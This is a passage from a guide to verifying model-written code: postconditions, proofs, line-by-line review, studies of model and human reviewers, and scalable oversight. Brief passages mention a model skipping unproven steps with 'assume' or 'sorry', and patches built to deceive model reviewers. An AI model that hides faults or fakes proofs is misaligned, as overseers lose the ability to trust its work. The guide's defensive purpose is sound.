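The method also found a few incorrect tests. In one, somebody had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, so a sound specification failed the check.

The altered outputs matter as much as the tests. The rule that allows half a cent of error per order accepts anything from 0.36 to 0.39 for three orders of 2.50. It scores 1 if the altered outputs are 0.26, 1.39, 3.90 and 39.00, because it rejects all of them, but only 0.5 if they are 0.26, 0.36, 0.38 and 0.40. Altered outputs should therefore resemble mistakes that programmers or models make. Some altered outputs may be correct, such as 5, 4 instead of 4, 5 for the common elements, so a perfect specification can score less than 1.

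### A postcondition for the commission function

With all amounts in whole cents, a postcondition for the commission function is

result = sum of ⌊rate × (amount − refund) + ½⌋ over all orders from the start day to the end day,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. For an order of 250 cents at 5%, the calculation gives 12.5 + 0.5 = 13. For 244 cents, it gives 12.2 + 0.5 = 12.7, which becomes 12.

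The next table compares this postcondition with three others. Each of the first three programs contains one mistake, and the last is the one the author wants.

| Postcondition | Rounds half a cent to the even digit | Rounds only the total | Skips partly refunded orders | Intended program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is not negative | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| The result is within half a cent per order of the exact commission | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
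| The formula, but without any order that has a refund | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| The formula | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |

The missing tie rule was a gap in the original pseudocode. Writing the formula closes it, because the author has to choose whether to round ties down, up or to the even digit. A model that writes the formula from the original pseudocode has to guess the rule, as does a model that writes tests from it.

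Rounding only the total is a *departure*. A postcondition catches it even if a model derived the postcondition's formula from the pseudocode, because the pseudocode is clear about rounding.

The line about refunds was a *misstatement*, so the postcondition depends on what the author derives it from. Translating the original line, "if refunded, skip it", into a formula gives the postcondition in the third row of the table. This postcondition is neither sound nor complete, since it accepts the program that skips partly refunded orders and rejects the one the author wants. A developer who trusts it would break correct code while trying to fix it.

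An author is more likely to notice the misstatement if they write down a rule that doesn't retrace the pseudocode's steps, such as "An order with a refund earns the same as an unrefunded order for the amount the shop kept". Under this rule, an order of 10.00 with 4.00 refunded must earn 0.30, like an order of 6.00. The original pseudocode gives 0 for the refunded order and 0.30 for the other. Someone who runs the shop can judge the rule without reading the formula or the code.

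### How well models write postconditions

In 2024, researchers used Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs and repairs, to test whether postconditions written by language models can catch real bugs. The postconditions caught one bug in eight. According to Lahiri, these included bugs missed by Daikon, an older tool that infers conditions from a program's runs.

Models from about a year later did no better. Zhang, Wang and Zhai (2025), in *Breaking the Myth*, had several models write postconditions for 1,134 methods affected by Defects4J bugs. They gave the models the comment describing each method and the outlines of related code, but not the method's own code. The best model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, caught 12.7% of the bugs, again about one in eight. Each model had ten attempts per method, and a bug counted as caught if any attempt succeeded, so an author who asks for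 a single postcondition should expect to catch fewer.

One method in the study turns text into a web page tooltip and should replace special characters, so that `<` becomes `&lt;`. An earlier technique produced the postcondition that the result must contain the original text. For the text "Hello <World>", this postcondition rejects the correct result and accepts one that leaves the characters unchanged, which could create a security hole. A reviewer could easily approve the postcondition because it looks obviously true.

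*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) provides newer and more detailed figures. It contains 420 Python and Java methods, averaging about 30 lines, from 121 open-source projects, with roughly 24 faulty versions of each. A set of postconditions counted as correct if the original method satisfied it in all tests, and as complete if it also rejected every faulty version.

| Model | Correct, one attempt | Complete, one attempt | Correct, best of five | Complete, best of five |
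|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 80.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 82.2% | 29.2% |

The figures average over three conditions: the models saw the code, the comment or both. The gap between correctness and completeness was widest when they saw only the comment, the condition closest to having pseudocode. Seeing the code helps, but a postcondition written from buggy code may describe the bug, as happened with the tests that models wrote for buggy Java methods.

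More than half of the incorrect postconditions that Zhang and Zhai examined misused the specification language, for example by referring to a value from before the call that didn't exist yet. About a third required something that neither the code nor the comment supported. A short guide to the language raised Sonnet's share of correct postconditions to 81.4%, but its share of complete ones only to 28.3%.

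Postconditions that were correct but incomplete usually constrained the returned value too little. They might check its type, a range or one special case, but not the main calculation. For the commission function, a typical example would be "the result is not negative". Results were also worse for longer methods and for methods that depend on other parts of the project. The models are from 2025, and current ones may well do better, but a postcondition that never fails may still be incomplete.

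*SpecMind* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of feedback helping a model write better postconditions. One function in the paper returns the greatest number in a list that occurs at least as many times as its own value, or -1 if there is none. Llama 4 Scout kept writing postconditions that began "the result is -1 or ...", which a program that always returns -1 would satisfy. Once the model could try out partial conditions before submitting one, it added the missing requirement that the result can be -1 only if no number qualifies.

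On 384 bugs from programming competitions, the same change raised the share caught within ten attempts from 27.9%, when the attempts were independent, to 39.6%. The model received a correct program, along with feedback from tests and faulty versions of that program. An author writing a new function has no correct program, but can produce similar feedback from the examples in the pseudocode. The author can alter the results in those examples and tell the model which wrong results its postcondition still accepts.

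These evaluations probably overstate the models' accuracy a little, because they judge postconditions with a limited number of tests. Prasetya and colleagues had 24 models write postconditions for 40 Python tasks and first checked the answers with handwritten tests that covered every branch of the programs. The researchers then added automatically generated tests, and 9.6% of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet answers that had passed the handwritten tests failed. None of the models, all from 2025 or earlier, solved every task.

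### What a proof involves

To prove that the commission function satisfies its postcondition, a verifier needs to know what remains true while the loop runs. Programmers call such a statement a *loop invariant*. Here it could be "After n orders, total is the sum of the correct fees for those n orders", where orders outside the period have a fee of 0. The proof has three steps:

1. Before the loop starts, n and total are both 0, so the invariant is true.
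2. If it is true after n orders and the code adds the correct fee for the next one, it is true after n + 1 orders.
3. When the loop ends, n is the number of all orders, so total equals the sum in the postcondition.

Code that rounds only the total fails at the second step. After one order of 250 cents, its total is 12.5 instead of the correct 13. The argument covers every list of orders, so it needs no test inputs.

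In Dafny and in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, the developer or a model writes the code, the contract and hints such as the invariant. The verifier turns each step into a logical formula and passes it to an automatic solver. If the solver fails, the code may be wrong, or the solver may only need another hint. In Lean, the developer or the model instead writes out the proof, and Lean checks it. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes syntax as the main obstacle in Dafny and Verus, and the search for a proof as the main obstacle in Lean.

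Models have become good at supplying hints. In *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes hints, reads the verifier's error messages and tries again. The system completed the proofs for 725 of the 782 programs in the benchmark DafnyBench, or 92.7%. But *P³* (2026), which compares such benchmarks, notes that DafnyBench supplies the code and the specification, so the model has to write only the proof. In AlgoVeri the model writes the code and the proof for a given specification, and in VERINA it writes the specification as well.

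Models did considerably worse at writing specifications in VERINA than at writing proofs in DafnyBench. Somewhat more than 40% of their specifications passed tests for both soundness and completeness. The benchmark first had language models try to prove that each specification matched a reference, but they succeeded in fewer than 4% of cases. VERINA is from 2025, and the two benchmarks use different languages, programs and models, so the comparison with DafnyBench's 92.7% is rough. Together with Zhang and Zhai's results, it suggests that an author should check a model's specification more carefully than its proof, since a verifier rejects a faulty proof but can't detect that a specification omits partial refunds.

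In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote specifications for 110 Dafny programs. For one program, it wrote a postcondition that was too weak in one attempt and one that was too strong in another. The verifier approved the program both times, but tests revealed both mistakes. So the author still needs examples even when there is a proof. If the specification for the commission function can't confirm that an order of 2.50 earns 0.13, or doesn't rule out 0.12, the author knows that something is wrong before reading the logic.

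An author should also look for steps that the proof skips, since a model that has failed to prove a step may skip it. In Dafny, `assume` tells the verifier to accept a claim without proof, and in Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. VERINA discards proofs that contain placeholders. Searching the finished files for these words takes a few seconds.

### Who can check the specification

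A successful proof shows that the program satisfies its specification. This guarantees that the program does what the author wants only if the specification is complete, meaning that every program that satisfies it does what the author wants. With a proof, the author therefore has to check whether the specification is complete instead of checking the code.

A specification is often easier to check than the code. The specification of a sorting function has two short requirements, whereas a fast sorting program may run to hundreds of lines. If the commission function becomes a long database query that processes orders in batches, the formula still fits on one line. For the simple loop in the original pseudocode, the formula helps little because it is about as hard to check as the loop.

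Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, agree with Lahiri that only the user can answer the new question, and point out that the user's description is usually incomplete. For example, "Create a file at /some/path" doesn't specify the file's contents, its owner or who may read it. A specification that faithfully translates this sentence will accept many programs, including some the user doesn't want.

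Councilman and colleagues make the specification easy for the user to read. Their system, Astrogator, works with Ansible, a language for configuring servers. It expresses the user's request in a formal language that resembles English, and the user confirms that this version is right. A verifier then checks the generated code against it. On 21 tasks, Astrogator confirmed 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. The approach benefits from Ansible's narrow purpose, and they don't expect their verification method to work for every language.

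Even a readable specification can mislead, as the experts' labels for the common-elements task showed. People tend to see what they expect in a familiar sentence. It may work better to show the author what the specification allows in a particular case. The author doesn't need to understand logical implication to answer "For the arrays 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the specification accepts an empty list. Is that right?" or to check "An order of 10.00 with 4.00 refunded must earn 0".

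A tool can find some of these cases without information about what the author wants. It can use Henniger and colleagues' condition for an unambiguous text to search for an input for which the specification allows two different results. The specification for common elements allows both "4" and "4, 5", so the tool would report that pair. It would also report "4, 5" and "5, 4", even though the author may not care about the order. The search finds gaps but not misstatements, so the author also has to check a few required results.

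### Specifications in ordinary language

Many developers now use "specification" to mean a document in ordinary language. Tools for *spec-driven development*, such as GitHub's Spec Kit, organise a coding agent's work around written requirements. Lahiri accepts that this makes it easier to trace code back to a requirement, and he describes formal specifications as an addition to such tools. But he objects that the requirements remain informal, so no program can check the code against them. The requirement "Round the commission to cents" has the same gap as the pseudocode, even with a number and its own heading.

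The argument for these tools is that they give the author a written requirement to correct before the code exists. The requirement also remains available after the chat session ends, so the next developer or agent can read it. Onagh and Nayebi's experiment with templates offers some support, provided that the tool prompts the author for edge cases, ties and forbidden behaviour instead of only supplying headings, but it did not test Spec Kit itself.

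Models can also check an informal specification to some extent. *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) presents a method for checking documents meant to describe existing code. A model derives questions and answers from the code. A second model call answers the same questions from the document alone, marking an answer as uncertain if the document lacks information or is ambiguous. If the two answers conflict, either the document or the code needs attention.

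However, the comparison is lenient and can match an exact limit in the code with a general statement that the code checks the limit. Like back-translation, it can therefore miss a detail such as the tie rule. An author can make the questions stricter by asking for results, such as "What does an order of 2.50 earn at 5%?" If a model can't answer this from the requirements alone, the requirements have a gap. The author can then add the answer to the document as an example and to the test suite as a test.

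## Review by people and by other models

Tests and proofs check only what someone thought to specify. A person who reads the code next to the pseudocode can also notice things nobody expected, such as a line that skips certain orders for no apparent reason. Reading the code alone and asking whether it makes sense is a weak review, because generated code often makes sense even where it departs from the pseudocode. Comparing the two line by line is slower but more reliable.

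### Matching the pseudocode with the code

1. Number the lines of both. If a line of pseudocode makes two demands, treat them separately.
2. Next to each line of pseudocode, write down the code lines that carry it out.
3. List the pseudocode that has no code.
4. List the code that has no pseudocode, and decide whether each of these lines can change anything the author cares about.
5. Choose a distinguishing input and work out by hand what the pseudocode and the code each do with it.

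Here is the body of the corrected pseudocode for the commission function, with all amounts in whole cents:

```
P1  total = 0
P2  for each order placed on or after start and before the day after end:
P3      if the order has no amount, stop and report its number
P4      kept = amount - refund (an empty refund field means 0)
P5      fee = kept × rate, rounded to a whole cent, half a cent up
P6      total = total + fee
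P7  return total, leaving orders unchanged
```

A model might write this program from it:

```
C1   def commission(orders, start, end, rate):
C2       total = 0
C3       orders.sort(key=lambda o: o.day)
C4       for o in orders:
C5           if not start <= o.day <= end:
C6               continue
C7           if o.status == "test":
C8               continue
C9           kept = (o.amount or 0) - (o.refund or 0)
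C10          total += kept * rate
C11      return half_up(total)
```

The program passes the developer's original test with two ordinary orders. The comparison still turns up four problems and one open question.

| Pseudocode | Code | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | C2 | Match |
| P2 | C4–C6 | Match, if `o.day` uses the shop's time zone |
| P3 | None | Dropped step: C9 counts a missing amount as 0 |
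| P4 | C9 | Match for orders that have an amount |
| P5, P6 | C10, C11 | The code adds unrounded fees and rounds only the total |
| P7 | C11 | Returns the total, but C3 has reordered the caller's list |
| None | C7–C8 | Addition: the code skips test orders |

The reviewer has to look up how the program calculates `o.day` to settle the time zone question. Skipping test orders may be sensible, and other parts of the shop's software may do the same, but the author should decide whether to skip them and put that decision in the pseudocode.

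A good input for the last step involves several rules at once. One such input has three orders at a rate of 5%: one of 250 cents in the middle of the period, one of 250 cents on the end day, and one of 650 cents with 400 cents refunded. The shop keeps 250 cents from each.

| Step | Total in the pseudocode | Total in the code |
|---|---|---|
| After the first order | 13 | 12.5 |
| After the order on the end day | 26 | 25 |
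| After the partly refunded order | 39 | 37.5 |
| Returned result | 39 | 38 |

Tracing can also catch a mistake that matching misses. If C5 contained `o.day < end`, a hurried reviewer might still match it to P2, but in the trace the order on the end day would add nothing. Tracing by hand is less reliable where the code calls other functions. Someone who believes that Python's built-in `round` rounds half a cent up will write 13 where the computer gets 12, so running such a call is safer.

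This procedure is good at finding dropped steps, additions and misplaced steps, because they are differences between the pseudocode and the code, but gaps and misstatements are harder to find. In the original pseudocode, "if refunded, skip it" matches the code `if o.refunded: continue`, and "rounded to cents" matches a call to `round`. A reviewer whose interpretation of these phrases matches the code will tick both lines. The trace doesn't help either, since the partly refunded order adds 0 in both columns. An author can expose the misstatement by adding a third column for the result they want and filling it in before looking at the other two.

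### How well people find mistakes

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested a similar comparison. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a postcondition that an older GPT model had written. The programmers could assume that the function was right and had to judge whether the postcondition described it correctly. They recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones.

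Participants accepted 74% of the correct postconditions and 51% of the incorrect ones. Half of the postconditions were correct, so an accepted one had only about a 59% chance of being right. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether or not their judgement was right. Experience with programming, Python or assertions didn't predict accuracy.

The difference was widest for a function that returns the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. Of the participants who saw the correct postcondition, 92% recognised it as correct, while only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed the mistake. The incorrect version requires the result to equal the values from the first list that also appear in the second. It is meant to exclude duplicates, but checks for them in the wrong list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the postcondition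 requires [1, 1].

Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging five of the postconditions. The programmers often compared the documentation with the postcondition clause by clause, much as a reviewer matches pseudocode with code. This worked well when a clause was missing, such as the requirement that all three inputs be whole numbers, but less well when every clause had a counterpart and one contained a subtle error. When participants worked through examples that could break a postcondition, it was usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

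These results are a reason to trace an input even when every line seems to match. In the main experiment, participants who caught an incorrect postcondition spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who accepted one spent 97. The extra time may have helped them find the error, or they may have spent it confirming an error they had already found.

Explanations in plain language didn't improve accuracy, even when they were exact. Participants whose explanations left out part of the postcondition were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for those who had no explanation. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the difference between incomplete and exact explanations was. Participants who read incomplete explanations were also more confident than those who had none. An author who receives code with a summary should therefore compare the code with the pseudocode before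 reading the summary.

Judging a postcondition differs from judging a program, and the functions were short textbook exercises, but people seem to have similar difficulty with programs. In Fakhoury and colleagues' user study, programmers who could only read the five candidates judged correctly 40% of the time. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. Labelling the author as a person or an AI made no clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

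Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving a change written by an AI than one written by a person. For AI-written changes, 55% considered their own reasoning through critical cases sufficient evidence, compared with 29% for changes written by people. The survey can't show whether respondents actually reason through those cases.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners reviewing four Python files. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a language model and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Participants looked at labelled passages longer, by up to 60% for complex code, but their eye movements were no more thorough. The study didn't measure how many of the planted faults participants found, so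 it is unknown whether the extra time helped. Only 14 of the 32 used the prompt, either as a requirement to check against or as background. Reviewers therefore may not compare code with the text it came from, even when that text is directly above it.

Outside software companies, checking seems to be even less formal. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) collects scientists' accounts of how they check generated code. About 53% mentioned running the code, 3% automated tests and 2% review by another person. The scientists' confidence was not reliably related to the methods they reported.

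### When the author is the reviewer

None of these experiments had authors review code that a model had written from their own pseudocode. Authors may have both an advantage and a disadvantage as reviewers. The advantage is that only the author knows that half a cent should round up, and the author can recognise a commission of 0 on a partly refunded order as wrong, while a colleague can only compare the code with the pseudocode.

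An author who reads "rounded to cents" may fill in the rounding rule they intended and not notice that the text leaves it out. A colleague is more likely to ask which rule to use. But a colleague's review doesn't guarantee correct code. In Wu et al.'s experiment, two colleagues checked each of the human-written descriptions, and models still often wrote wrong programs from them.

An author and a colleague can divide the review. The colleague matches the lines of the pseudocode to the code and notes every phrase that could mean two things, while the author works out the expected results without looking at the code. An author who works alone can approximate this by waiting a day, then writing down the expected results before opening the pseudocode or the code.

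### Twice as many changes at one company

These experiments give each reviewer a few pieces of code and enough time. In a company, the number of changes can grow faster than the number of people who can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before someone merges it into the shared code.

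Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Not all of this rise is due to AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate of AI's effect is a factor of 1.46. The company had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so they regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

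Review changed more than the headline figure suggests.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share of pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

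Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, since it declined only a little and AI-written pull requests were about as likely to be merged as others from the same author and month.

It would be easy to conclude that the thinner review did no harm. But developers revert a change only after somebody has noticed a problem and decided that undoing the change is the best remedy. Let d be the share of changes with a fault, n the share of those faults that somebody notices, and r the share of noticed faults that developers repair by reverting. The share of changes that they revert because of a fault is then

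d × n × r.

Suppose that 4% of changes have a fault, people notice half of these faults, and they revert half of the changes in which they notice one. The revert rate is then 1%. If the share of faulty changes rises to 8% but people notice only a quarter of the faults, the revert rate is still 1%. These numbers are invented, but less careful review could plausibly both let more faults through and make people less likely to notice them.

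n starts low for silent divergence. An agent who receives 0.12 instead of 0.13 is unlikely to complain. If the shop discovers the mistake a year later, a developer will probably correct one line rather than revert a change that much other code now depends on.

Flat revert rates still suggest that the new code didn't often fail in visible ways. If it had regularly crashed or broken important features, developers would probably have reverted more of it. He et al. similarly see evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out some loss of quality, since their measures don't cover defects, incidents or maintenance problems.

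They also looked for follow-up repairs. In the two weeks after an AI-written pull request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. However, bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6 at the usage levels of April 2026, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. They can't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old defects or new ones. To measure silent divergence, the company could take a random sample of merged changes and ask the author of each to work out the right results for a few unusual inputs.

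Review time is also a poor measure of review quality. At this company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than comparable ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports the opposite for five coding agents, whose pull requests merged faster on average than those written by people. The agents' pull requests may have merged faster because they were smaller and more focused.

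### Models as reviewers

The automated reviews that replaced some of the human ones usually come from language models, and early models were poor at this task. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked 12 models to judge 1,860 programs written for competition problems, in a benchmark called CodeJudge-Eval. In the easiest version, the models had to say whether a program was correct, failed to compile or had some other error. GPT-4o gave the right answer for 84% of the programs, but a model that always chose the most common answer would have been right for 81%. Some models that could solve a problem still misjudged other programs written for it.

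Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether programs met the requirements in a short description. The models couldn't run the code. Each task had a correct program and one with a bug. On one set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 2% of the faulty programs and rejected 26% of the correct ones. On another set, it rejected 59% of the correct programs.

More detailed instructions led models to reject more correct programs. When GPT-4o had to answer only yes or no, it rejected 26% of the correct programs on the first set of tasks. When it also had to explain its verdict and propose a repair, it rejected 73%. Jin and Chen classified the models' reasons for rejecting correct programs. Almost half were claims of faulty logic, often without an example to demonstrate the fault, and 14% were requirements that the description didn't contain. Some of these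 rejections may have been based on reasonable readings of a vague description. But an author who gives such a review to a coding agent risks moving the code further from the intended logic. In the astropy case, a reviewing model's question led the agent to add a method nobody had requested.

Current models that can run code make the opposite mistake more often. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that agents had written for Django. All of the patches passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but 55 were wrong and 35 were correct by the researchers' corrected labels, which rely mainly on a stricter set of tests. The models saw the problem description and the project's code, and they could write and run their own tests. A setting controlled how much effort they put into each review.

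| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

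These patches are harder to judge than Jin and Chen's programs, because each had already passed one set of tests. That makes them a good comparison for code that looks right and passes the author's own tests. More effort helped, but even the best reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

Such a reviewer's usefulness depends on how many of the changes are wrong. Suppose Opus reviews 1,000 patches at high effort and 167 are wrong, which is about the share that the stricter tests find among Django patches that pass the ordinary ones. It rejects 91 of the wrong patches and accepts the other 76. It also rejects about 48 correct patches, so roughly one rejection in three is a false alarm. If only 50 of the 1,000 patches are wrong, close to the failure rate of the agents that Cuadron and Gupta tested on single requests, it rejects 27 wrong patches and 54 correct ones, so two rejections in three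 are false alarms. The rate at which Opus rejects correct patches is uncertain because it is based on only two rejections among 35 correct patches.

The figures also depend on which patches count as wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the three reviewers, later judged that the problem descriptions for 32 of the 55 wrong patches may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. Some of the reviewers' apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct readings of an incomplete description. Without those 32 patches, the sample is too small to confirm that more effort helps. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose software uses AI review to decide which changes may proceed, but the results are unflattering and show no sign that this influenced them.

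Reports from daily use are better evidence of usefulness than of accuracy. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) describes a trial in which nine experienced developers used a model reviewer for 15 days. Four said it saved them time. When asked what was lacking in poor reviews, four said the tool sometimes only explained the code, three said it focused on irrelevant areas, and two said it made false claims. The tool found bugs in all 15 snippets where the researchers had planted them, but those bugs were fairly easy to find.

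*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sun and colleagues of over 22,000 AI review comments on GitHub. Developers were more likely to change their code if a comment contained a concrete suggestion. But a confident suggestion can be wrong, so a code change is poor evidence that the comment was right.

### Whether a second model is an independent check

A second model that reviews the first one's code sees only the pseudocode and the code, so where the pseudocode is ambiguous, it can't tell which meaning the author intended. Suppose two authors write the same pseudocode, with "rounded to cents" and no rule for ties. One wants half a cent to round up, and the other wants it to round to the even digit. If both receive the same code, it is right for only one of them, but a reviewer has the same information in both cases and no basis for giving different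 verdicts. This also applies to a human reviewer who doesn't know the author's intention.

| Error | Reviewer with the pseudocode and the code | Reviewer who also has the author's worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Departure | Can find it | Can find it and may be able to demonstrate it |
| Gap | Can report that two results are possible, but not which is right | Can tell which is right if an example covers the case |
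| Misstatement | Can only suspect it | Can find it if an example contradicts the text |

Reviewers can do more than accept or reject code, and when the pseudocode has a gap, the best thing they can do is ask about it. Ratings of how closely code follows pseudocode, such as the adherence scores in *Pseudo2CodeQA*, don't show when the pseudocode itself is wrong.

The second model has all the information it needs to find departures from the pseudocode, but it may misread the pseudocode in the same way as the first. The probability that a misreading of a line gets past both is the probability that the writing model misreads the line times the probability that the reviewing model then makes the same mistake. If each model misreads one line in 20 and their mistakes are independent, this happens once in 400 lines. If the reviewer repeats 60% of the writer's misreadings, it happens about once in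 33 lines.

Shen and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence about whether model reviews of the same patch err independently. Because of a programming error, they had removed three patches from the sample before the reviews began. They later had all three models review these patches at low, medium and high effort. Two of the patches were wrong by the corrected labels, and all 18 reviews of those two accepted them. If the nine reviews of a wrong patch had been independent, with the acceptance rates from the main experiment, the chance of all nine accepting it would have been less than 1%.

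This result comes from only two patches and three Anthropic models, and models from different companies may share fewer mistakes. Still, it fits what Richter and Papadakis found when they asked one model for ten programs. Asking the same reviewer again is also unlikely to help much. When Opus reviewed 20 patches a second time at high effort, its verdict did not change on any of them.

Models may also share memories of existing code. Given only the problem descriptions, Opus reproduced on average 67% of the changed lines in the official fixes, not counting lines that appeared in the descriptions. Models that classified its 270 reviews judged that its memory of the official fix was decisive in 107 of them. In those reviews it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in the others. The remembered cases may have been harder, but a reviewer that recognises a task may also check less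 carefully for differences in the new version.

An author can make the reviewing model more independent of the model that wrote the code by giving it a different task. The reviewer could work out the results for several inputs from the pseudocode before seeing the code, then match the code to the pseudocode line by line and report each difference with an input and the two results. The author can check "Three orders of 250 cents earn 38 in the code and 39 in the pseudocode" by running the code once, whereas "The rounding looks wrong" requires the author to trust the reviewer or study the code. The author learns less from a review that reports nothing, because the reviewer may have missed the same thing as the model that wrote the code.

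### Scalable oversight

An author who can't read all the generated code faces a small version of what AI safety researchers call *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems when their work is too extensive or too difficult for people to check completely. Researchers usually hope that AI systems can help with the checking, so that people can supervise more or harder work than they could alone.

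The amount of review work is already a problem at the companies that develop AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. At least one person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, though weighting the figures by contributor removes this difference. People also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time.

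OpenAI tried an early form of assisted checking in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model trained to point out mistakes in ChatGPT's code. It was meant to help the people who rate a model's answers for training. OpenAI reported that CriticGPT found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but that it also described bugs that didn't exist. People working with it made fewer of these false reports than it did alone.

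Later experiments suggest that the form of help matters. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, explanations in plain language did not improve people's judgement. In Fakhoury and colleagues' study, two well-chosen tests more than doubled the share of correct judgements. The tasks differed, so the results aren't directly comparable. But a person given a test judges one concrete result, while a person given an explanation has another text to compare with the code.

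Asking about concrete results works for the commission function because somebody can say what each result should be. This method is harder to apply when nobody knows the right answer, such as when a model designs an experiment or proves a theorem that no one else can follow. People then have to judge the model's reasoning as well as its results.

Nearly all the mistakes in these experiments were either unintentional or simple bugs that researchers planted. Scalable oversight also has to deal with faults that a model hides on purpose. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which a model judged security patches built to deceive it and was right only 55% of the time on average.

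## Deciding how much checking a change needs

Few changes need every kind of check. Each check misses some kinds of mistake almost entirely, so the best choice for an author with limited time depends on which mistakes would matter. The table applies to code that a model wrote from the author's pseudocode.

| Check | Gap | Departure | Misstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model, comparison of several programs | Often: different readings give different results | Sometimes: only some of the programs may contain it | Rarely: every program follows the same wrong line |
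| Tests with results the author worked out | Yes, if an input reaches it | Yes, if an input reaches it | Yes, if the author calculates from what they want, not from the text |
| Tests a model wrote from the pseudocode | By luck: the model has to guess the missing rule | Yes, if an input reaches it | No: the tests expect the wrong result |
| Postconditions | Yes, if the author makes the missing choice while writing them | Yes, if they are strict enough | Only if they state a rule the author didn't derive from the text |
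| Human review | Sometimes: the reviewer has to notice a second reading | Yes, if the reviewer compares line by line and traces an input | Only if the reviewer knows what the author wants |
| Model review | Can report two possible results, but can't choose between them | Often, but the reviewer may repeat the misreading | Can only suspect it |

The entries describe which problems a check can find, not how often it finds them. A generated test counts as an author's test once the author has independently worked out its expected result.

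Misstatements are the hardest to find. If the pseudocode misstates what the author wants and the code follows it, comparing the two more carefully only confirms that they match. Someone has to compare what the program does in a particular case with what they want it to do. An author may spot the mistake while rereading "if refunded, skip it", but probably only by picturing an order with a partial refund and working out what the line does to it, which is also a comparison of behaviour.

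However much time there is for checking, the author should therefore spend some of it judging results without looking at the text. For the commission function, this could mean spending ten minutes checking its results for a few of last month's orders.

### How checks combine

Suppose three checks miss 40%, 50% and 60% of all faults. These figures, like the others in this subsection, are invented. If the checks miss faults independently of each other, the share that escapes all three is

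0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12,

so 12 faults in 100 remain. But if the other two checks also miss every fault that the best one misses, 40 remain, and the weaker checks have added nothing. In general, the share that remains can be as high as the smallest of the three miss rates.

Checks overlap in this way when some faults are hard for all of them. Suppose 30 of the 100 faults are misstatements, all three checks rely on the pseudocode, and the checks miss the other 70 faults independently.

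| | 30 misstatements | 70 gaps and departures | All 100 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check A misses | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Check B misses | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Check C misses | 30 | 30 | 60 |
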